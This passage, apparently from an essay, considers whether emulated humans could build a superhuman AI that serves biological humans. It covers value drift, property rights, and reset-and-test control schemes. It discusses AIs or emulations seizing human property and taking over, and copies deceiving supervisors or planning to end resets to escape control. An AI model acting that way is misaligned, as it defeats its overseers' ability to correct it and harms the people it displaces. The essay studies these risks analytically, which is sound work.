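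This argument does not by itself support a conclusion about AI, because competition acts on what emulations do, while the AI would serve what they want. An emulation that works all day to pay its rent may still long for music, and if it helps to build a superhuman AI, it may ask for a world with concerts in it. Bostrom allows that some agents might stay competitive by permanently suppressing such inclinations. Competition would probably change what emulations want eventually, because those who love the work need less persuading to do it, but emulations could go on wanting music long after they had lost the time for it.

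As an illustration of how fast selection can work, take a lineage that makes up 1% of all emulations and grows 1% faster than the rest in each copying generation, perhaps because its members don't miss music. If its initial share is *p* and its growth advantage is *s*, it equals all the others combined after *n* generations, where

*n* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / ln(1 + *s*).

With both at 1%, *n* is about 462. If a generation takes a week, that is about nine years.

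| Initial share | Growth advantage per generation | Generations to reach half the population | Time at one generation a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 462 | 9 years |
| 1% | 10% | 48 | 11 months |
| One in a million | 1% | 1,388 | 27 years |
| One in a million | 10% | 145 | 2.8 years |

A lineage's initial rarity matters surprisingly little, and much less than the size of its advantage. A lineage that starts out ten thousand times rarer takes only three times as long to spread.

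The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, nobody restrains copying, and other lineages don't imitate the successful one. Imitation could speed up the change. Bostrom notes that groups that expect to lose may cut back on the activities they value before competitors overtake them.

### Deliberate alteration of minds

Operators could produce profitable traits deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear. Shulman imagines them training thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next round and deleting the rest. They could also change the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most such changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Superorganisms would find this easiest, because their members would accept deletion.

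Some improvements might raise the risk of insanity or changed values. A comfortable society could refuse them. Shulman argues that in a society on subsistence wages, competition could force almost everyone to adopt them, because a lineage that fell behind couldn't pay for its hardware. Suppose, again for illustration, that each upgrade has a 2% chance of changing something important about its users' values. Any single upgrade looks like a reasonable gamble, but after fifty, the chance that nothing important has changed is only 36%. Shulman thinks earlier humans and earlier emulations might have considered the eventual population "utterly devoid of value".

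Uploads could even run an evolutionary algorithm on themselves by making many copies with random changes to the brain, testing them for intelligence, keeping the best and repeating. A post on an online forum argues that this could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is better at improving the next. Since nobody understands brains well, it would be very hard to select for intelligence without also changing values.

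The post also argues that because most random changes to a brain are harmful, the search would create many psychologically broken copies, and only uploads who weren't horrified by that would go ahead. If the first uploads were also unusually tolerant of risk, the people running the search would be among the least likely to worry about keeping their values stable.

The post still concludes that getting uploads first is probably safer than first building AI designed from scratch. It predicts that AI designed from scratch would lead either to about the best achievable outcome or to extinction, depending on whether its designers get its goals right. Uploads would start with human values and might corrupt them only partly, so they are more likely to produce an outcome much worse than the best possible but much better than extinction. They also carry a slightly higher chance of something worse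 than extinction, because human brains are capable of malice. Uploads could reduce the drift by leaving long gaps between rounds, or by stopping once they were a little smarter than humans and then designing a safe AI. But everyone able to run such a search would have to show the same restraint.

One commenter objected that a slight change in goals could produce a large change in outcomes. A mind might keep its cruelty and desire for power but lose its compassion. The post's author replied that it depends on the kind of change, which seems right. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among its makers' aims in proportion to how much they care about each. If the makers' concern for biological humans falls from 20% of the total to 10%, biological humans still get 10 units, which might be plenty in a very rich world, but if that concern disappears, they get nothing.

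It's also unclear how well the search would work. Some people think brains are too fragile for random changes to achieve much, although some patients can still think and speak after brain damage, which suggests otherwise. Unless operators find a quick test of intelligence, each round would have to last long enough for the altered minds to attempt difficult tasks, which would give other emulations time to notice the search.

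### Whether the AI would come first

Most of these causes take time to change values, and emulations might finish the AI first. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles in a month or less and an era that lasts only a year or two. With weekly generations, the lineage with a 1% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to 1.7% in one year and 2.8% in two, a change hardly anyone would notice.

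With a 10% advantage, though, it would have 59% of the population after one year and more than 99% after two. The advantage may be larger than 10%. Shulman thinks that running short-lived copies of an emulation at its most productive moment might multiply its output severalfold on short tasks, which would strongly favor lineages that accept deletion. But the cost of early emulations could slow this shift, since nobody would be producing a new generation every week if the world could run only a couple of thousand of them.

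The team that builds the AI also needn't resemble the rest of the population. A government could pay for the computing of a few carefully chosen emulations, so they would never have to outbid anyone for hardware. Competition might still affect them indirectly. Shulman points out that a country that restricts such practices could fall behind one that doesn't, and a government afraid of losing might press its team to accept risky upgrades.

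Finishing early would not fix a badly chosen founder or a faulty learning rule, since either would be there from the first day. It would also give up much of what made emulations attractive as AI designers. A team that spends 20 subjective years on safety instead of 4,000 will probably see its values change much less, but it will also have far less time to solve alignment.

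## The view that shared law matters more than shared values

Hanson predicted in 1994 that competition would change emulations' values, but he doesn't think biological humans should worry much about it, since he expects that every generation would dislike its descendants' values. He thinks it matters much more whether emulations and biological humans live under the same law. For example, a retired teacher can live on dividends from companies whose staff have never heard of her, and she doesn't need to know what they value as long as she gets paid and nobody robs her.

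### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He thinks they would want to live near people they knew, sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and be safe from theft and violence. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about selling skills but would otherwise want the same things. He doubts that readers would look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or compare countries' answers to surveys about values.

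Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, biological humans will be like retirees. They will have little to offer an employer, so they will mainly need robots to respect their property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people's savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the new world.

He thinks newcomers' values still matter a little. A keen hiker would prefer newcomers who stay off her favourite trails, and someone with unusual tastes in food benefits from newcomers who share them, because local shops will stock more of what they like. He also grants that newcomers might vote to overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

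He was writing about robots of every kind, but the argument fits emulations particularly well because they would remember paying rent and signing contracts, and so would already understand what property is.

### Living on investments

In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most emulations earn barely enough to exist, while biological humans live comfortably on their investments in the emulations' economy. Hanson had explained in 1994 how the money could reach humans. An emulation borrows the price of its hardware and repays the loan out of its wages. Anyone who owns shares in the lender receives part of those wages, and so could lose their job and still get richer every year. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan sums up the prediction as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Simon thought population growth would make people richer, and Malthus thought it would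 keep them poor.

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that humans will be rich "collectively". But someone who owns nothing will get no dividends, and her wages may not be enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production depends on something scarce that investment can't quickly expand, cheap artificial workers could push wages below what a human needs to survive. An emulation has to pay for its computer but doesn't need food.

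Hanson therefore wants everyone to have assets or insurance before emulations arrive, and he warns that the change could take as little as five years. He has also suggested letting people exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. If people don't prepare, he would rather governments tax uploads and compensate the losers than ban uploading. He acknowledges that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

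### Three reasons to fear strangers

Hanson's 2010 post *Seek Peace, Not Values* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson answers that Chalmers gives no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners.

One reason people worry about differences in values is an instinctive fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so it was probably best to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Since then, people have developed trade, contracts and treaties, which work between strangers as long as each side can roughly predict what the other will do and translate what it says. Hanson thinks differences in values matter mainly to this fear, which he considers out of date.

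Another worry is that rich strangers might outbid us. When cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower wages relative to everyone else, and most horses were no longer worth the cost of keeping. Hanson replies that for many purposes we need absolute wealth, and that relative wealth matters only for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Different values can help here, because neighbours who prefer mountains won't bid for houses on the coast.

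The third is war and theft, which he takes more seriously.

### Richer every month, with a smaller share

To judge the fear of being outbid, suppose biological humans start with half the world's wealth, all in one investment fund. The emulation economy doubles every month, roughly as Hanson expects, but the fund doubles only every two months, perhaps because its owners spend some of the returns. Factories multiply with the economy, so manufactured goods keep their prices. But the amount of land stays fixed, and if everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on it, the fund can buy a share equal to its share of wealth.

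If the fund's initial share is *s*, the fund doubles every *F* months and the economy every *D* months, then after *t* months the fund can buy 2^(*t*/*F*) times as many manufactured goods as at the start, and its share of wealth is

*s* × 2^(*t*/*F* − *t*/*D*).

| Months | Manufactured goods the fund can buy (start = 1) | Share of land the fund can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 12.5% |
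| 8 | 16 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 64 | 0.8% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 0.01% |

After a year, people could buy 64 times as many cars and medicines as before. Most would be delighted if all they had given up was the sea view. But if they needed 1% of the world's land to grow food, they could no longer afford that land after about eleven months. They would also become unable to afford electricity if its supply couldn't grow as fast as the economy, and emulations would want it very badly.

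People could protect themselves by owning the scarce things from the start. A farmer who already owns her land can keep it by refusing to sell, without having to outbid anyone. She would still be vulnerable to a tax on the land's market value, because in this example that value would rise about 4,000-fold in a year while her investments rose 64-fold.

The fund might do much worse than this. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares future humans with the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the growth was in new industries, where founders could start small and reinvest their profits without needing an aristocrat's money. Investors today can buy an index fund of large companies but not a share in every start-up, and even when they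 own shares, the managers know far more about the business than they do.

According to the essay, if incumbents lose even 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. How much they keep depends heavily on the rate of loss. If a round takes a month and Hanson's era lasts two years, losing 1% a round would leave humans with 79% of their original share, while losing 20% would leave them with about 0.5%. The essay suggests that incumbents' actual losses are probably above 50%.

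*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* draws a more optimistic lesson from the aristocrats, who adapted to a changing world. It suggests that individual humans could thrive while their relative influence fell. The two essays disagree less than they seem to, since the more pessimistic one also says almost everyone might live in abundance as the human share approaches zero. In 1994, Hanson told readers to get used to the idea of "a rich but marginalized lineage".

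A marginalised shareholder can live well, but she can't decide what kind of AI the emulations build. Biological humans could refuse to finance a project that ignored them, but their refusal would hardly matter if they held 0.8% of the world's wealth rather than half. They would have to use their wealth early to influence the AI.

### Keeping the peace

All of these calculations assume that nobody simply takes the fund. Hanson says that humanity's methods for preventing war and theft rely little on empathy and mostly on making commitments and monitoring whether people keep them. He would therefore put more effort into improving those methods and less into comparing values.

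He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions to settle disputes within each group and between the groups. He had already given the reasoning in 1994, when he asked why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. His answer was that they know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he thought it unwise to banish uploads to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

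Hanson's own book makes the first recommendation hard to follow. He expects biological humans to live far from the emulations' cities, and a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so the two groups could hardly be neighbours, let alone best friends. They would have to rely mostly on shared institutions, and a shared rule might not treat them equally. If a court gave everyone 30 days to appeal, as experienced by a typical emulation, a biological human would have about 43 minutes.

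*The Age of Em* also offers a reason for emulations to protect people they never meet. Emulations' minds become less flexible with age, so after a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete, and they retire to a much slower speed. The book points out that we don't kill retirees and take their things, partly because we have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Emulations don't expect to become human, but once retired they would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

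Caplan thinks this protection wouldn't last. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, he supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. Because emulations live through millennia in one human year, he put the chance of seizure in any human year at around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, but this doesn't address Caplan's calculation.

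The result depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. Caplan's 40% implies about 100 generations a year. Early emulations would probably run at no more than five times human speed. At that speed, a calendar year contains only a fifth of a 25-year generation, and the same assumption gives a risk of about 0.1%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent, whereas a legal system might become safer the longer it lasts.

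### Trading with an AI or being loved by one

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, agrees with Hanson only about people who each want things for themselves. If one person wants pleasure for herself and her neighbour wants croquet, his odd tastes make no difference to her. But advocates of shared values hope for an AI that wants *her* to have pleasure. Grace asks readers to compare the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of having its dearest wish be to please you.

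Through trade, the retiree gets only what her money will buy, which may be very little land after a year. An AI that cared about her would give her land for free. So even if an emulation never breaks a law, its self-regard does more harm than Hanson's argument suggests, because the retiree loses everything a more generous builder would have had the AI give her.

Grace nevertheless expects laws to get more attention than values, and thinks they should. An outsider can't easily tell what a much cleverer mind wants, but can often tell whether it has broken a simple rule. For example, an inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but has almost no chance of finding out whether its policy on breaks was the best possible by some agreed set of values. Grace adds that talk of the values "we" should give an AI overlooks that nearly everyone will have to trust whoever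 builds it. Biological humans would be in this position if emulations built the AI.

She makes an exception for an AI so powerful that nobody but its programmer has any say. In that case, she thinks the AI's values may matter most.

### Why the strong might respect the property of the weak

Legal ownership is worth something only if other people respect it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace human labour, society will have less incentive to care about humans. Young people today could in theory take everything their elders own, but they love their parents, expect to grow old themselves and would find it hard to organise. An emulation might share the first two reasons for restraint, but a designed AI would not necessarily share either, and it might be very good at organising.

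Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, offers a reply that doesn't depend on anyone's kindness. His paper *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property. He argues that if some AIs then robbed humans, every other AI would wonder whether it would be robbed next. Fewer would work or invest, so there would be less for the robbers to buy.

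Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% when the Bolsheviks confiscated property between 1918 and 1921. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the confiscations don't explain the whole decline.

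Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal. They use game theory to argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though conflict badly harms both. They would give AIs the basic rights companies have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. Assadi says that they assume AIs will still want to hire people, while his proposal covers humans who do no work at all, a group that would include most biological humans in Hanson's scenario.

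Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked Assadi why AIs couldn't rob those who contribute nothing, since an AI with a job would know that it was safe from the same treatment. Assadi answered that later models will make that AI obsolete too, and it will then be living on its savings as the humans are. It therefore doesn't want to set a precedent that those who contribute nothing may be robbed.

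This reply is stronger for emulations than for most AIs, because emulations who build a superhuman AI will make themselves obsolete. They will want it to respect the property of minds that no longer work. But they could also tell it to protect only retired emulations, since whether someone runs on a computer is at least as clear a distinction as whether she lives in Alaska.

Filan also asked about AIs so good that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would fear something like a general strike by weaker AIs. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers. Assadi replied that the strikers might destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap minds may always be better value for simple jobs. Since superorganisms could also fill vacancies with copies, they would have less to fear from a strike than a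 human employer does.

Assadi said that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. Filan suggested that humans might be equally unable to understand the arrangements advanced AIs make with one another. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, and Amazon leaves him alone. That's a good reply as long as both depend on the same courts, but it's a weaker guide to what Amazon would do if it ran the courts.

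The historical cases are mixed. Assadi acknowledges that British settlers in Tasmania took everything from the people they found there, but he says the gap in technology was enormous and the two groups had never shared a legal system. The Cherokees are a harder case for him. They had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had signed treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's government took their land. Assadi may be right that this was irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to fight on instead of negotiating, but the treaties still didn't protect the Cherokees.

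Filan also worried that once one AI had seized some human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of seizing property, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that the AIs might police one another. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

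### An AI above the law

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everybody else combined. Such an AI would have no trading partners to frighten and no reason to fear being the next target. He gives only a 5 to 10% chance that AI software will improve itself explosively on a fixed supply of chips. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise predicts many distinct AI systems, which would value a legal settlement partly as protection against each other.

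However, the number of systems may matter less than whether they compete. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* treats any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if its parts don't seriously compete. By that standard, a million instances working for the same lineage are one AI. Assadi also accepts that a well-coordinated society of AIs would be as dangerous as a single AI if it outgrew the rest of the economy very rapidly.

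Shared law could work well among emulations but fail once they finished their AI. Emulations have reason to leave human property alone as long as they need lenders, customers and courts. An AI that needs none of these will respect property only if its builders have designed it to. A reader of Hanson's 2009 post objected that builders who can make a robot value obedience to the law can give it other values too.

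Obedience to the law might still be one of the better values to choose, because it would be easier to check than love of humanity. But an AI that enforced existing property rights would give nothing to people without property. A law-abiding AI would also obey a new law confiscating human property, which emulations might have the votes to pass.

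## Whether emulations could hold their values steady until the AI is built

An AI that no court can punish will protect biological humans only if its builders still want it to when they finish it. Emulated builders have an unusual way of staying the same until then, because their operators can restore a saved state whenever the current copies begin to change.

### Saving, testing and starting again

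Shulman described the method in 2010. Suppose the emulation is a woman called Ruth, and the operators save her when she is well rested and firmly committed to building an AI that serves biological humans. They start some copies and test them by questioning them at length, staging situations where they could betray the project, and watching the software for signs of what they really want. Later copies from the same file start with the same motives, so the results apply to them too. The operators then put as many copies to work as they need, deleting each one and replacing her with a fresh copy before her experiences can change her views.

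Ruth has to agree to this, and Shulman thinks some people already would. Some might regard losing a day and restarting from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might mind dying but care more about the cause. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Emulations who agreed to such terms would form one of his superorganisms.

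Even a selfish person has a reason to make her copies loyal to one another. If she is about to split into two people and cares equally about both, she does best when each cares about the other as much as about herself. But this loyalty may do little to protect biological humans. Even if each copy would die for her lineage, the lineage can still be selfish as a group, and an AI that served it could leave everyone else without electricity.

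Superorganisms might also take extreme risks. Shulman imagines one launching a surprise attack that destroys its rival, knowing that retaliation will kill 90% of its own members. It could replace them from saved states once it had built new hardware, but the biological humans living among them would have no saved states.

### Inspectors who forget what they saw

The same tools could help two countries keep an agreement not to race each other to build a superhuman AI, even if each suspects that the other's inspectors would be spies. Shulman proposes joint teams made up of copies from each side's superorganism. A team would run inside a program whose code both countries could read. Its members would watch the same camera feeds, and each would have a separate way to raise the alarm. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on hidden information. The operators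 would regularly return the team to its saved state, so it would forget any secrets it had seen.

If enough countries joined, these teams could enforce rules worldwide and give an AI project's developers time to work without worrying about rivals. Shulman also imagines a state where one loyal copy watches each resident. The state could use these copies to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny.

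Shulman later returned to the subject with Finnveden and Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years. Past regimes changed when a leader died and the successor wanted something different, or when soldiers joined a coup. Software needn't die, and an AI guard that is reset every week won't gradually lose faith in the government. The essay claims only that such stability is feasible, and it mostly concerns designed AI, partly because human minds change over time and partly because each copy of a person might pursue its own happiness.

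Resetting an emulation to a saved file also preserves the mistakes in that file. If Ruth realised after ten years that she had been far too sure she knew what was good for other people, a reset would erase that insight along with any corruption. Her operators would have to decide which changes counted as drift, and they might call it drift whenever she disagreed with them.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks Shulman underestimates how hard it is to keep values the same. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that can be put into any number of minds with very little effort. In a large mind,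 values may be tangled up with the rest of it. Copies who adapt to different jobs might then come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

He also expects brief copies to be bad at innovation. If one Ruth spends a year learning mathematics and another spends it learning computer security, there may be no easy way to merge them into a Ruth who knows both. A single Ruth with some training in everything would probably be worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already fitted humans for loyal teams, so making her even more loyal might weaken something else, such as her mental agility.

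Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more easily. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay. Keeping that agreement requires much less commitment than devotion to a group does. Emulations would need property law anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law between copies of one person would take little extra effort. He accepts that copies of one highly trained emulation might do all the work in some occupations and cooperate slightly better as a result, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination than that on larger scales.

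This is a strong argument against expecting one superorganism to take over the economy. It is a weaker argument against using resets in an AI project, because the project might employ only a few dozen emulations, and Hanson agrees that small groups can share values closely. Contracts would also be a poor substitute in such a project, since nobody could enforce them against builders who had an AI above the law.

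His point about innovation, though, is a serious problem for a research team. A payroll clerk can start each month with no memory of the last one, but a researcher who has forgotten last year's results will have to relearn them by reading.

### Fifty thousand intakes

Bostrom's hypothetical project has 50,000 subjective years for safety research. If its staff return to their saved states every subjective year, the project will go through 50,000 cohorts of researchers, each relying on notes from the one before.

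To see how much this could slow research, suppose researchers restart every year, work 2,000 hours in that year, and add eight hours of essential reading for each year of research they complete. Once the project has done 125 years' worth of research, newcomers will spend half their year reading. As it approaches 250 years' worth, they will barely finish the notes before their reset, and research will almost stop. In general, if researchers restart every *T* years and one year's worth of research takes *r* years to read, the project can never do more than *T*/*r* years' worth. In this example, *T* is 1 and *r* is 0.004.

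| Time between resets | Intakes in 50,000 years | Research done if a year's work takes 8 hours to read | Research done if a year's work takes 1 hour to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50,000 | 250 years' worth | 2,000 years' worth |
| 10 years | 5,000 | 2,500 years' worth | 18,400 years' worth |
| 50 years | 1,000 | 12,300 years' worth | 39,300 years' worth |

With weekly resets and eight hours of reading, the limit would be five years' worth.

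The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Students today learn calculus in far less time than it took to invent, because later writers found shorter explanations, and researchers can divide up a subject so that nobody has to read everything. But for the last intake to spend only half its year reading, the notes from each earlier year would have to take just 1.2 minutes to read.

To avoid the rereading, Shulman suggests that the operators could let Ruth learn what a job requires, save her again, and start short-lived copies from the new snapshot. But she would be older in that snapshot, and her values might already have changed. If the project saved her again every year and always restarted from the latest version, its final template would have 50,000 years of experience, and going back to it would undo almost none of the drift in her values.

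*AGI and Lock-in* suggests finding the smallest change to a trusted mind that would give it a needed skill, then testing the result. This would be an excellent solution if knowledge and values were easy to separate, but in humans they don't seem to be.

### Drift through the notes

Values could also drift through the notes. Suppose an early intake writes down a clever argument that biological humans don't know what is good for them. A fresh Ruth begins with her original values, but she trusts the writer, who is a version of herself, and has the same blind spots that made the argument convincing. She adds a slightly stronger version. By the 300th intake, the notes may describe the question as settled, even though no copy has changed her mind much. A copy who came to hate the resets could also leave her successors a plan for ending them.

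There would be many opportunities for a harmful idea to enter and persist. If each intake had a one in 100,000 chance of adding a harmful idea that later intakes never removed, the chance of this happening at least once in 50,000 intakes would be about 39%.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards. Operators could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and treat any conclusion that depends on the order as suspect. They could also show a fresh copy an accurate summary of what a more experienced copy now wants. If the fresh copy is confident that this breaks a rule she never wanted broken, the experienced copy's values have probably drifted. Majority votes among copies could remove random changes, but not a mistake that every copy would make.

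The most useful proposal for an AI project is probably to let researchers work for long periods while copies with much less exposure to the subject supervise them. The supervisors would have to approve every new idea or design. This would save most of the rereading, but they would still need to understand what they were approving. The essay's tests also work best when the tester is at least as capable as the person being tested, and a Ruth with 50 years' more experience might easily fool a fresh Ruth.

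An institution very worried about value drift could forbid its staff to consider troublesome arguments, and could even halt progress in philosophy. That would be an odd policy, because the staff's job is to work out what a superhuman AI should value.

### Slower change and outside checks

A project could instead accept some drift and try to limit it. If it enhances its emulations, it can leave more time for testing between upgrades, or stop after a few. If each upgrade carries a 2% risk of an important change in values, the chance of getting through fifty upgrades unchanged is 36%. If slower testing caught and reversed nine out of ten such changes, that chance would rise to about 90%. Stopping after five upgrades without the extra tests would also give about 90%, and doing both would give 99%.

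Stopping early doesn't depend on the tests being any good, but the emulations would have to design the AI without being much smarter than they were at the start. Either policy is hard to maintain if a rival project is racing ahead.

The project could also check its emulations against the people they came from. If the scan had left the biological Ruth alive, she could meet her emulation regularly and say whether they still agreed. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a one-hour meeting as six weeks, so meetings would have to be rare. At five times human speed, the meeting would feel like five hours, which seems manageable. A saved copy would be more convenient because it could run as fast as the emulation it was checking, and it would be the only choice if the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain.

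But a saved copy is a worse judge of whether emulations are favoring themselves. Once she is running, she is an emulation too, and she may see nothing wrong with an AI that gives emulations most of the world's electricity. The biological Ruth would notice at once. She would still represent only herself, and her values would change as she got older, but she would at least stand to lose from an AI that favored emulations.

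Another approach is to design the emulations' surroundings. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) summarises a talk by Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford, who argued that value drift depends on an environment that people can shape. She urged people to consider what would lead emulations to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, proposed using what we know of human psychology to choose candidates and design institutions in advance, so that emulations would have an interest in following the rules. For example, emulated researchers might receive a comfortable retirement only after biological reviewers had approved the AI. This incentive could fail because the AI itself could offer them a much better retirement.

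### The moral cost

In their talk, Salamon and Shulman compared testing and retesting emulations in tightly controlled roles to the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch any inmate at any time. They called the picture dystopic. That description fits if emulations are conscious, because the operators would be repeatedly deceiving, spying on and deleting people.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets her think she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory before trying again. It finds that she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so it keeps returning her to that state. It also creates short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem.

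Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: through her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They add that the company would have to show there were no other wrongs, including harms that humans can't experience or imagine. They don't claim ethical alignment is impossible, but they think even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary person's would require a justification.

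They also doubt that simple changes would solve the problem. Keeping backups might make deletion less serious, but it could mean wrongfully creating more people, and somebody would have to make sure nobody ever destroyed them. Emma's consent wouldn't solve the problem either. The company shapes her values before she can agree to anything, and can't fully inform her because its tests depend on deceiving her.

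Ruth's case is better than Emma's in one respect. Ruth was an adult with her own values before the scan, so she could agree in advance to resets, deletion and even unannounced staged tests, and her copies would remember agreeing.

A decent project would let a copy who changes her mind refuse deletion, but a copy who no longer accepts the terms is the kind of changed copy that the resets should remove. Instead of deleting her, the project could take her off the work and either pause her or let her retire. That would be much kinder, but a permanent pause isn't very different from death, and a growing population of retired Ruths would need computers to run on.

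Mistreatment could also make the AI less safe. A copy who learns how many of her predecessors the operators deleted may reasonably wonder whether biological humans deserve her help. Choosing to emulate people who don't mind deletion would reduce this danger, but if they consider a backup as good as survival, they might build an AI that sees no harm in scanning everybody and destroying the bodies.

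### What a trial could show

Researchers could answer some of these questions before giving power to any emulation. They could start with ten emulations of different people, let them do ordinary research for 20 subjective years, and regularly compare them with fresh copies made from their saved states. Both groups would face the same dilemmas, including how to divide scarce electricity between emulations and biological humans. At five times human speed, the trial would take four years.

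If most of the ten emulations had changed in the same direction, the cause would probably be the software or their surroundings, and the project would need resets or better learning rules. If they had barely changed, a short project might not need resets at all. But ten is too few to rule out rarer failures. Even if 26% of emulations would develop dangerous values, all ten would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing. Running more copies of the same ten people would not help much, because the copies would share the same weaknesses.

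A separate experiment could address the dispute between Shulman and Hanson. Researchers could train copies of one person for different jobs and measure how far their values diverged. They could also give a fresh copy several years of notes, then measure how long she took to extend the work and whether reading the notes had changed what she wanted. If she caught up within a week with her values intact, frequent resets would look much more practical.

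It would be harder to find out how the emulations would behave with real power, because they would know they had none unless the researchers deceived them, as the company deceives Emma. A team that passed a 20-year trial might reasonably get the job of designing an AI over the next 20 years, but the trial would provide very little evidence of what they would want after 50,000 years.

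## Whether AI aligned to emulations counts as success for biological humans

Suppose the emulations pass every trial and build an AI that does exactly what they want. A biological woman might then be richer and healthier than anyone in history. She might also find that nobody asks her opinion any more, or that all her friends have uploaded and left her as one of the last people with a body. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether things have turned out well for her, because they judge success by different standards.

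### Five standards of success

By the simplest standard, an outcome succeeds if living biological humans get what they currently want, for themselves and for the world. Their wishes count even if they are selfish or based on mistakes.

Someone who cares more about staying alive than about having a body might prefer to judge success by personal survival. On the version of this standard that favours uploading, a person survives as long as somebody in the future has her memories, character and intentions, and got them from her. Philosophers call this psychological continuity.

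Informed reflection can overrule present wishes. By this standard, an outcome succeeds if people alive today would approve of it after learning the relevant facts and thinking hard about them. A man who finds emulations disgusting might approve of a world full of them once he had got to know a few. (Designers could also make such approval the goal of an AI, but here it serves only to judge results.)

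Impartial welfare is the total wellbeing of all conscious beings. If emulations are conscious, a subjective hour of an emulation's happiness counts as much as an hour of anyone else's.

Finally, the biological species continues if enough people with human bodies go on living and having children. They needn't be happy, and nobody alive today needs to be among them.

The table applies these standards to four possible worlds. In the fourth, the emulations behave exactly like the generous emulations in the first but have no experiences.

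| Standard | Faithful emulations provide for humans | Drifted emulations leave humans comfortable but without influence | Everyone uploads willingly, then values drift | Emulations provide for humans but aren't conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present wishes | Mostly met | Met for people who want comfort, but not for people who want a say | Met at first, but not for people who want their values to last | Mostly met, except for people who hoped to live on as emulations |
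| Personal survival | Yes | Yes for biological humans, doubtful for uploaded ones | Yes at first, then less and less | Yes for biological humans, probably not for uploaded ones |
| Informed reflection | Probably approve | Depends on how the values changed | Depends on how the values changed | Probably disapprove |
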